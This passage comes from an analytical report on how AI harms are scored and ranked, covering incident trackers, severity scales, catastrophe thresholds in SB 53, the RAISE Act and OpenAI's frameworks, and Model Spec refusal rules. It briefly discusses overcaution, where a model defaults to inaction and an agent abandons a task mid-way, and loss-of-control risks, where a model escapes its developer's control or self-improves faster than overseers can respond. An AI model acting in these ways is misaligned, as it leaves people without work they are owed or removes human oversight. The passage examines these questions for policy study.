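| Utilitarianism | Large groups of users; ecosystems |
| Duty-based ethics | Living individuals |
| Rights-based ethics | Individuals; ethnic groups |
| Ethics of care | Marginalized groups; individuals who depend on others |
| Social contract theory | Public institutions; democratic norms |
| Rawlsian justice, which gives priority to the worst-off | Vulnerable groups; cities, states and nations |
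| Environmental ethics | Land, oceans, the climate and outer space |

If a chatbot gives voters the wrong election date, a social contract theorist would start with the damage to the election, while a duty-based ethicist would start with the voters the chatbot misled.

These entries simplify the theories. For example, a utilitarian gives a large group more weight only because more people suffer, and would count each member's suffering just as much if that person were alone. The table has no numbers, and Khan and Prithula give no rule for choosing between theories that disagree, so a company could pick whichever theory prioritizes the harm that is cheapest to prevent.

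Khan and Prithula score how directly each theory condemns each category of harm. Their averages imply that they gave 3 points for direct condemnation, 2 for indirect and 1 for conditional. Physical or medical harm has the highest average, 2.91, followed by social, cultural and political harm at 2.73. Financial or occupational harm averages 1.91. A higher average does not mean a more severe harm, because a theory can condemn a slap as directly as a murder. The grades are also Khan and Prithula's own judgments. They report that all 11 averages are statistically significant, but that result was almost guaranteed because the tests compare each average with zero and no grade was below 1.

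Their ranking by irreversibility is different, with environmental harm first, infrastructure damage second, bodily harm third and financial harm last. Putting infrastructure above bodily harm is odd, since in their notes they describe infrastructure damage as partially reversible unless people die.

### Scoring incidents with a language model

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores individual incidents. A large language model reads the reports of each case in the AI Incident Database and rates the harm in 13 categories, each on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The scale is similar to the one in the 2026 expert survey on prioritizing AI risks. Ten of the categories come from CSET's work. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

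The tracker rates each incident separately in every category and gives no overall score, so it doesn't directly rank a death against a privacy breach. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the totals don't distinguish a trivial privacy breach from no reported breach.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how reliable such ratings are. Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds independently rated ten incidents from their reports, using the original ten categories. Their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, even though the measure gives partial credit for close ratings. The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings. Several language models' ratings matched these joint ratings at least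 as closely as the reviewers' original ratings had matched each other.

A model that clears this bar may be as good as a human reviewer, but the bar is low because two human reviewers can read the same reports and still disagree about how bad an incident was. Better reporting could fix the disagreement that came from incomplete reports, but some probably came from different views about severity. Models can also give different answers when they repeat the same task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the best at matching the joint severity ratings, but across all the classification tasks it repeated its own answer only 69 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these figures is precise, because there were only ten incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, an overview of the tracker and its 1,600 incidents, warns that nobody has yet completed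 a systematic validation.

The scale would have a more basic limit even if every rating were perfect. The tracker's team notes that a scale for single incidents misses "diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as labor displacement. Suppose 5,000 firms each replace two translators with an AI system, so that 10,000 people lose their jobs. Newspapers are unlikely to report any one of these decisions, and a model given a report of one would probably rate the harm as minor.

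### What AI Harmonics means by "concentrated"

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to rank whole categories of harm without measuring severity. They use an ordinal scale because people may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss, and financial loss worse than a minor inconvenience, without agreeing how much worse.

Their data are 816 annotations from AIAAIC, made in March and April 2024. Each links an incident to a category of harm and an affected group. The annotations probably cover a few dozen incidents at most, because the dates fall within AIAAIC's testing rounds, which covered 39 incidents.

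The annotations contain no severity ratings, so Vei and colleagues ranked the affected groups instead. Their order, from lowest to highest, is artists and other creators, "subjects" (people a system targets who have little control over it), businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. They call this order illustrative and invite users to replace it.

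To score a category, they first work out what share of its annotations falls on each group. They then draw a curve that moves right by each group's share and up by one equal step per group, starting with the lowest. The score, called AIH, is the area under the curve:

AIH = sum over all groups of f(k) × (2k − 1) / (2M)

Here M is the number of groups, k is a group's place in the order, and f(k) is its share of the annotations. The fraction is the average height of the curve above that group's share.

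An invented example with three groups shows how this works. Artists rank lowest, users come next and the general public ranks highest. A category has ten annotations, one for artists, two for users and seven for the general public:

0.1 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 3/6 + 0.7 × 5/6 = 0.70

In a second category, seven annotations are for artists, two for users and one for the general public:

0.7 × 1/6 + 0.2 × 3/6 + 0.1 × 5/6 = 0.30

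In the everyday sense, both categories are equally concentrated, because seven out of ten annotations fall on one group. They get different scores because AIH measures how high in the order the harm falls. The formula is in fact just a rescaled average rank:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) / M

The average rank in the first category is 2.6, and (2.6 − 0.5) / 3 is again 0.70. Users of the method only have to supply an order, but averaging the ranks treats every step in that order as equally large, an assumption that an ordinal scale was supposed to avoid.

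On the real data, political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm each scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms are the most concentrated and need urgent attention.

"Concentrated" here means that the annotations mostly fall on groups near the top of the order. It doesn't measure how many people suffered or how badly. A crash that kills a car's owner counts the same as one that bruises the owner, because both affect a user. The score for political harm corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9, so most of the affected groups must have been the government and the general public, which Vei and colleagues had placed at the top before calculating any scores.

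They also calculated how much ranking the groups differently could change the scores. Political harm and physical harm could each score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. The illustrative order gives political harm almost its highest possible score. Most annotations of physical harm concern vulnerable groups and users, so ranking those two groups at the top would give physical harm almost its highest possible score.

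Vei and colleagues nevertheless call their ranking stable. When they made up to five random swaps between neighboring groups, the new rankings of harms had correlations of at least 0.97 with the original. This test covers small disagreements, such as whether investors should rank above businesses, but not larger ones, such as whether the general public belongs near the bottom because each member usually loses very little. The order of the groups has to assume an answer to whether a small loss to everyone outweighs a heavy loss to a few, which is the point in dispute between diffuse and concrete harms.

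### Leaving the weights to the user

SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, gives regulators a list of AI harms and benefits to score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). It lets them decide how much weight to give each category, because a category's importance may vary with the sector and context. This is reasonable up to a point, since privacy matters more for a system that stores medical records than for one that sprays crops.

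The advice on choosing weights mostly helps a regulator decide whether a category of harm applies. The weight for physical injury depends on whether the system could hurt anyone, and the weight for privacy depends on whether it handles personal data. If a hospital system could hurt patients and also handles their data, the regulator still has to decide how much a privacy breach should count relative to an injury.

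The choice of weights can change which AI system ranks as more harmful. Suppose a regulator adds up weighted harm scores for two systems. The first scores 5 for physical injury and 1 for damage to social and democratic structures, while the second scores 1 and 4. With equal weights, the first system ranks as more harmful, by 6 to 5. If the regulator doubles the weight on social damage, the second ranks as more harmful, by 9 to 7.

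Even the unweighted scores don't always measure severity. For physical injury, a regulator should give a 5 if there are clear risks, such as when a system has few safeguards, and a 1 if its safeguards are adequate. The score for economic loss depends on how far a system widens existing inequalities. A pricing program that cost a wealthy company millions could therefore score 1, although SCSP lists that kind of financial loss as an example of economic loss.

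### Harms without a date or a victim

Harm scores are limited by the records they draw on, and incident databases record some harms far better than others. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists and so overrepresents events that attract attention or fit a current debate. When CSET checked in March 2023, more than 99 percent of the database's reports were in English. Companies rarely publish details of how they develop their systems, so problems that arise before launch are probably underrepresented too.

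Trends in reported incidents are hard to interpret because they partly reflect which harms make the news. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. People do use these systems to cause a great deal of harm, but a fake video of a politician is also easier to report on than a biased loan decision that its victim never learns about.

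The number of entries is also a poor measure of how many people were harmed. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which drove many families into debt, and one for a football camera that mistook a Scottish referee's head for the ball.

The largest gap concerns harms that are not discrete events. Hoffmann lists AI's energy use, students who rely on AI too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. None of these has a date or an obvious first victim. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. This is very weak evidence that AI does little damage to the environment, because a data center that draws power every day does not produce an incident report.

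Smuha noted in 2021 that certain features make societal harm hard to see. Khan and Prithula call several of these features, such as long delays, "meta-harms". They leave analyzing them to future work, and the scoring schemes still have no good way to include them.

Researchers would need data on whole populations, such as employment figures, electricity records, school results and health surveys, because more incident reports would not close this gap. Ward's estimates of teenage depression in the New Mexico case came from studies of this kind. Such data have the opposite weakness to incident reports, since they can show that more people are lonely or out of work but seldom how much of the change is due to AI.

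## What trade-offs are built into AI severity scales and catastrophe thresholds?

Unlike a list of harms, a severity scale has to rank its entries, so whoever writes one must decide how many deaths belong on the same level as a given sum of money or a given amount of damage to elections. Placing two kinds of harm on the same level sets an implied exchange rate between them. Laws and company policies that define a "catastrophic" AI risk also set one, because they usually name a number of deaths and an amount of damage and treat either as enough.

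### Reading a rate off a scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Alexander Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, uses a scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm. Four of the kinds look like this, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities, limited misinformation | Contained breach of basic data |
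| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermining of institutions | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
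| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Two harms on the same level aren't necessarily equal, because each level is a band. Level 4 includes both 100 deaths and a million. The exchange rate is easiest to read at the edges of a band, where both harms reach the boundary together. If "casualties" means deaths, the rates are:

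- bottom of level 4: $100 million / 100 deaths = $1 million per death
- top of level 4: $10 billion / 1 million deaths = $10,000 per death
- bottom of level 5: $100 billion / 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death.

The US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, is about 14 times the $1 million per death implied at the bottom of level 4 and 1,420 times the $10,000 implied at the top. To match it, the catastrophic level for financial loss would have to start at $14.2 trillion. The implied value per death falls because the number of deaths grows 10,000-fold across level 4, while the financial loss grows only 100-fold. This probably results from choosing round numbers for each column rather than from a belief that deaths matter less when there are more of them.

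The scale can also be used to decide which fault to fix when the company has time for only one. A leak of 10,000 home addresses is on level 3, and one broken wrist is on level 2 if it counts as a moderate injury, so the company should fix the leak. But level 3 also includes the deaths of up to 99 people. Its upper limits are a million people's data and 99 casualties, or about 10,000 people's data per casualty. By that ratio, the leak is roughly as bad as one death, which few people would accept without knowing who lived at the addresses.

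The scale handles injuries poorly. Level 2 has no limit on the number of injured people, so if "casualties" on level 3 means only deaths, a fault that paralyzed 1,000 people without killing anyone would be "minor". If "casualties" includes injured people, as it often does, level 3 treats one injury like one death.

Saeri and colleagues knew that the columns might not match. They write that authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship nobody can remove, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also changed the scale after six experts tested it while thinking aloud. The catastrophic level for financial loss had started at $10 billion, which the testers found too low compared with the other columns, and some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that every year. Raising the threshold to $100 billion increased the rate at the bottom of level 5 from $10,000 to $100,000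 per death, but it also left a gap in the scale where a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

### What the experts concluded

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons, and can change their own. This one ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they had expertise in, out of 24 AI risks, so some risks had 163 raters and others as few as 34.

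For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over the five levels to show how likely each was in the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Without such efforts, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophic harm |
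|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With pragmatic efforts, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None fell below 5 percent.

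Two diffuse harms, power centralization and false information, therefore scored almost as high as weapons. The averages for the five harms are too close together to rank them. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but they are also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 25 percent for power centralization and 9 to 18 percent for false information. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that subject experts tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

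Averaging the levels also hides differences in expected harm, because it treats every step on the scale as equally large. Suppose one risk is certain to cause harm at level 3, and another has an even chance of level 1 or level 5. Both average 3, but the first kills at most 99 people, while the second kills more than 500,000 on average if its level 5 harm consists of deaths.

### How far the scale could explain the results

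The financial column may have raised the severity ratings of diffuse harms. A loss of $100 million is enough for level 4, the same level as 100 deaths or an authoritarian takeover. Spread over eight billion people, that loss is just over one cent each. The threshold might be sensible for a single accident, but the experts were rating everything a type of risk might do over five years, and some of them added up losses worldwide in their comments.

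One expert, writing about false information, put the cost of scams in Australia at around $10 billion a year and the worldwide cost far above "the catastrophic $20B level". That level is the scale's $100 billion divided over five years. Another expert, commenting on power centralization, expected large AI companies to squeeze out promising startups, and rated the harm "severe" because investors and lenders could lose between $100 million and $10 billion. A third worked out what would happen if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year each lost a year's work:

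1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion

A million engineers being unemployed for a year counts as catastrophic, as a million deaths does, even though one expert thought it could happen in a future where society was flourishing. Most people would prefer the unemployment to the deaths.

Other evidence suggests that many experts didn't reason this way. One wrote that cyberattacks already cost more each year than the catastrophic level requires. If all the experts had agreed and considered only financial losses, their estimated chance of catastrophe for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100 percent instead of 21 percent. Another expert rated disinformation by the democratic norms column because it seemed the most relevant. The scale probably also understates the worst political outcomes, because it stops at level 5 however long a dictatorship lasts.

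The best check on the scale is a separate question that did not use it. All 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 percent), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent). Power centralization's high rank therefore doesn't depend on the dollar bands, though this question measures worry and not only severity. Deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality also made the top five, so experts clearly worry about AI's effect on public knowledge. Accidental false information did not make the top five, so the scale may have had more to do with its score.

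### The thresholds in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. At the boundary, that is:

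$1 billion / 50 people = $20 million per person

This is somewhat more than the value of a statistical life, but the 50 people can be injured rather than killed. On the Department of Transportation's scale, where a critical injury counts as 0.593 of a death, 50 critical injuries are worth about $421 million, less than half of California's figure. The definition also treats 51 deaths the same as 51 injuries from which people recover in hospital.

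The dollar rate per person changed while the bill was going through the legislature. A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, which implies $10 million per person. That draft counted damage to "rights in money or property". The later wording, which another Assembly analysis gives as damage to or loss of property, may exclude some pure economic losses, such as a market crash that wipes out savings without damaging or taking anything.

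The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that copied California's definition, including its threshold of more than 50 people. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

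Both laws count harm only if it comes from a single incident involving a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) adds that California's definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activities of the federal government.

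The single-incident rule excludes scattered deaths as well as damage to elections. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 60 patients in 60 towns, no single incident would have killed more than 50 people. The threshold also doesn't add deaths and damage together. An attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million of damage would fall short on both, although counting each death as $20 million would bring the total to $1.7 billion.

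The reporting deadlines in the same laws rank harms differently. Cooley notes that developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The shorter deadline applies even if only one person is at risk, and there is no equivalent for property of any value.

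### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling its models' most dangerous abilities, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both amounts are imprecise, so the implied exchange rate between them is too. Reading them as 5,000 people and $500 billion gives $100 million per person killed or gravely injured, but the rate could be as low as $22 million ($200 billion and 9,000 people) or as high as $450 million ($900 billion and 2,000 people).

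OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for complying with California's law and European rules. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. It leaves out California's "serious injury", but the word "including" before these figures makes them examples, not a complete definition. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

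| Threshold | Implied rate per person | Does it count injuries? |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi scale, top of level 4 | $10,000 | Unclear |
| Delphi scale, bottom of level 5 | $100,000 | No |
| SB 53 | $20 million | Yes, if serious |
| RAISE Act as first signed | $10 million | Yes, if serious |
| RAISE Act as amended | $20 million | Yes, if serious |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | $20 million | Not in its figures |
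| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | About $100 million | Yes, if grave |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model called Astra was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

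### Rights and manipulation in EU rules

The EU's AI Act avoids numbers in its main definitions of harm. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

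In the EU, one death or one breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights is enough for a serious incident. If a hiring program unlawfully rejects one woman because of her sex, that could be a serious incident, but the same program could reject a million women without creating a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

The Act separately defines systemic risk for the most capable general-purpose models. The definition covers risks that significantly affect the EU market, including through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. Because it contains no numbers, it doesn't imply that a life is worth $10,000, but companies and regulators have to decide for themselves how much harm to society is as bad as a given number of deaths.

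The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. Three resemble items on California's list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which roughly means using AI to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, even if nobody dies or loses money as a result.

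The Code calls for companies to set measurable risk tiers, but OpenAI has so far set them for only three of its four risks, leaving out harmful manipulation. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines harmful manipulation to include election interference and influence operations, and calls the company's approach to it "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after release often works better than testing it beforehand. That may be true, since an influence campaign depends on fake accounts and audiences that a laboratory test can't reproduce. Without tiers, however, OpenAI has not stated a level of manipulative ability at which it would have to add safeguards or delay a release.

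### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had such levels for persuasion. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and explained that persuasion did not fit the new criteria. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

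The new OpenAI framework tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to harm, the harm must be severe, and the company must be able to measure the capability. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to put right.

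Persuasion does not easily meet most of these criteria. Governments and parties spread propaganda long before 2021, and its effects usually build up slowly. Criteria that require measurable, immediate harm tend to exclude the slow, hard-to-trace societal harms that Smuha described, however bad they are. The definition of severity is another obstacle, because an AI campaign that ended free elections in a large country would count as severe only if someone could show that thousands of people would die or suffer grave injury, or that the damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

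OpenAI does accept an indirect path to harm in the case of AI self-improvement, which the 2025 version made a tracked category of its own. OpenAI expects that if a model speeds up AI research, new dangers could emerge faster than the company can notice and control them. A similar argument applies to elections and courts, since damage to them makes later abuses harder to stop. The best reason for treating the two differently is that self-improvement is easier to measure. OpenAI can compare a model's research work with that of its own engineers, but an experiment in which a chatbot changes a volunteer's mind is weak evidence of what would happen in an election where every party has a chatbot.

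This is a better reason to use different tools for persuasion than to have no threshold for it. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked category needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI can investigate influence operations without ever having to choose between adding safeguards and stopping a release or further development.

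### Is a threshold a price?

People who write thresholds can object that the arithmetic misreads them, because a threshold determines when duties apply, not what a life is worth. An airline that limits cabin bags to 10 kilograms and 55 centimeters has set two separate limits, and a bag that exceeds either one goes in the hold. The airline isn't claiming that a kilogram is worth 5.5 centimeters. OpenAI similarly explains in its framework that it also works on many harms below its definition of severe, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention.

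The history of these laws supports this defense. New York doubled its implied rate from $10 million to $20 million per person by copying California's definition, and there is no sign that its lawmakers had reconsidered the value of a life. OpenAI uses rates of $20 million and roughly $100 million at the same time for different purposes, which would be contradictory if the rates were moral prices.

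Whether the defense works depends on what the law requires when a risk crosses the threshold. In California and New York, large developers mainly have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, send regulators summaries of their assessments and report serious incidents. Other laws still apply below the threshold, and the family of one person killed by an AI system can sue for wrongful death. If legislators lowered the property figure to $100 million, companies would also have to cover smaller cyberattacks in these documents, but this would not weaken anyone's protection from biological weapons.

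The threshold would have mattered more in New York's original act, which banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley reports that the amendments removed the ban. Under the ban, the figures would have helped to decide which dangerous models the state could keep off the market. OpenAI's "Critical" level has a similar role inside the company, and meeting it takes substantial resources. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. When computing power and staff are limited, using them to meet a threshold leaves less for harms that no threshold covers, so a company's thresholds affect its priorities even if nobody intended them to.

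The defense fails for the Delphi scale because Saeri and colleagues used it to compare risks with one another, so a change to one column can change the ranking. They acknowledge that small changes in the wording of the levels could move individual risks across their 10 percent line. If the catastrophic level for financial loss had started at $14.2 trillion, unemployment and scams would probably have scored lower and biological weapons about the same.

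When a threshold leaves out a harm entirely, as SB 53 does with election damage, that harm triggers no duties under the law. This is a concern unless another rule covers the harm. Tort law usually covers injuries. California passed a separate law against deceptive AI-made election content, but a federal judge blocked most of it in 2024.

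## Which harms do AI companies tell their models to refuse, and which do models refuse in practice?

Refusal rules apply to every message a user sends, whereas catastrophe thresholds affect a few large decisions a year, such as whether to release a model. A user might ask a chatbot for a stranger's home address, the full lyrics of a song, or a letter to turn a nervous neighbor against the mayor. Whether the model answers fully, partly or not at all, it puts the user's interest above or below someone else's.

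### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The latest version, dated October 29, 2026, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation and makes most rules defaults that users and developers can change. Minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

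The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He found that the "red-line principles" were unchanged and the order of authority was fundamentally the same. The October 2025 version is therefore still a good guide to the structure, though OpenAI has reworded many individual rules.

OpenAI (2025) committed to red lines on how anyone may use its models. It ruled out helping with "critical and high severity harms", including torture, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance. It also ruled out manipulation at scale and "eroding participation in civic processes", and promised to safeguard people's privacy in their interactions with AI. The red lines cover bodily, rights and diffuse social harms without ranking them, but none is specifically about lost money or damaged property.

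Below the red lines, every instruction has one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule. OpenAI alone can change a system rule, while developers who build products on the model can change the levels below that. A user can cancel a user-level default by asking explicitly, and a mere hint in the conversation can cancel a guideline. Some of the October 2025 rules were:

| Request | Level | What the model should do |
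|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Root | Never produce it, even by translating a user's text |
| Steps for making weapons or illegal drugs | Root | Give general facts without usable detail |
| Private information about a person | Root | Decline, even if the information is online |
| Full song lyrics or a paywalled article | Root | Decline, and offer an analysis or other help |
| Political messages that target a person or demographic group | Root | Decline, and offer a version for a broad audience |
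| Hateful content about a protected group | Root | Decline, but allow critical discussion |
| Erotica or extreme gore | System | Decline outside artistic, medical and similar contexts |
| Insults | User | Avoid them unless the user explicitly asks |

Root rules have lexical priority over users' requests, so they override a request however much the user would gain. The hierarchy barely ranks harms, though, because it puts rules about song lyrics and nerve gas on the same level.

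A rule's level determines who can switch it off, so putting two rules at the same level doesn't mean OpenAI considers the harms equally bad. If the privacy rule were a user-level default, a stalker could cancel it by asking for the address. A rule that protects an outsider from the user usually has to be at root or system level to work, whether the outsider could lose their life or a royalty payment.

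OpenAI's strictest rule, like the European ban on torture, did not simply follow the number of deaths a harm could cause. OpenAI let its models translate or summarize restricted material, such as weapons instructions, if the user supplied the text, reasoning that someone who already has the text gains little from a translation. It made no such exception for sexual content involving minors, though a recipe for a biological weapon could kill far more people. A police analyst may need a bomb manual translated, but hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for a sexual story about a child.

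OpenAI's treatment of tobacco also suggests that expected deaths do not determine the rules. The model should decline to give the quantities and temperatures for making methamphetamine, but it should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user wants one, and OpenAI counts opening with ethical objections as a violation. Tobacco kills more than seven million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. The rule makes sense only if legality matters, along with how directly the model's answer contributes to the harm.

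Mowshowitz reports that in the new version, OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of root rules emphasizes physical harm less, and exposing private information and breaking the law more. He thinks this is a mistake, but adds that most of the key elements remain. A model that follows the new text should still refuse to help build a bomb, so the change is weak evidence that privacy now outranks bodily safety.

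### Elections and the limits of a refusal rule

The red line on civic participation is broad, but the October 2025 root rule on political manipulation was much narrower. It depended on the method of persuasion, not on how many people the message would reach. A model could write a persuasive speech for a candidate that millions of people might hear, but not a letter that played on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

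There is a reasonable argument for this. People other than the recipient may never see the private letter, so they can't reply to it as they could to a public speech. A ban on all political persuasion would also burden speech that a democracy needs. OpenAI dealt with mass campaigning through its usage policies, which let it act against accounts. But the model's rules don't cover the accumulated effect of many permitted messages.

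No refusal rule covers a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong election date, because the voter's question is innocent and the harm comes from the answer. OpenAI used to call such mistakes "execution errors" and now includes them in a larger class of failures that originate with the model. Judging a company only by what its models refuse would miss this harm.

### When two root rules conflict

The October 2025 version required the model to default to inaction if two root rules conflicted. Most root rules are prohibitions, so a model that does nothing can usually obey all of them at once. European human rights law can make its ban on torture absolute for a similar reason.

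Suppose a user writes that her sister has taken an overdose at a new boyfriend's house and asks the chatbot to find his home address. Sharing it would compromise his privacy but could help save her sister's life. If the model treats this as a conflict between root rules, it will withhold the address. It can still tell the user to call emergency services, who have better ways of finding the house.

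Making inaction the default prioritizes people the model might harm by acting over people it might harm by doing nothing. This is often defensible for a chatbot, because the user can look elsewhere, but it is harder to defend for an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave doctors unable to open them.

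In the new version, OpenAI has a root-level rule that its models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. But Mowshowitz notes that the general rule on controlling side effects has moved down from root to user level.

### Why OpenAI does not ask models what is good for society

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) rejects replacing most of these rules with an instruction to do whatever is best for everyone. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a chain of command, even when some people dislike the result in particular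 cases.

OpenAI adds that greater intelligence would not solve the problem. It may make a model better at mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it does not by itself determine how to trade one value for another. If a model were told only to "be helpful and safe", it would also make every decision about what to refuse, and the public would have nothing specific to argue about.

OpenAI already makes moral judgments when it decides that a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company but not a manipulative letter to a neighbor. But because these rules are written down, the neighbor, the smoker and everyone else can see and dispute them, which they can't do with a model's private judgment.

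Written rules mainly miss diffuse harms. A rule against bomb instructions is easy to write because a single answer can be dangerous. But Smuha observed that societal harm often builds up from acts that do no noticeable damage on their own. A model that follows written rules will help with each of those acts unless the company has foreseen the combined harm and written a rule against it. A model that judged the good of society for itself might notice the pattern, but it might also refuse to help one side in an ordinary political dispute. OpenAI warns in its new text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

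Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model or the reader how to handle hard cases. Only hard cases show which harm OpenAI would put first.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google is more open about weighing harms against benefits. Its December 2024 generative AI policy bans uses that include child exploitation, violent extremism, fraud, violations of privacy or intellectual property, and misleading claims about democratic processes. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or if substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm. OpenAI's October 2025 rules on weapons instructions and private data allowed no exception for educational or historical purposes.

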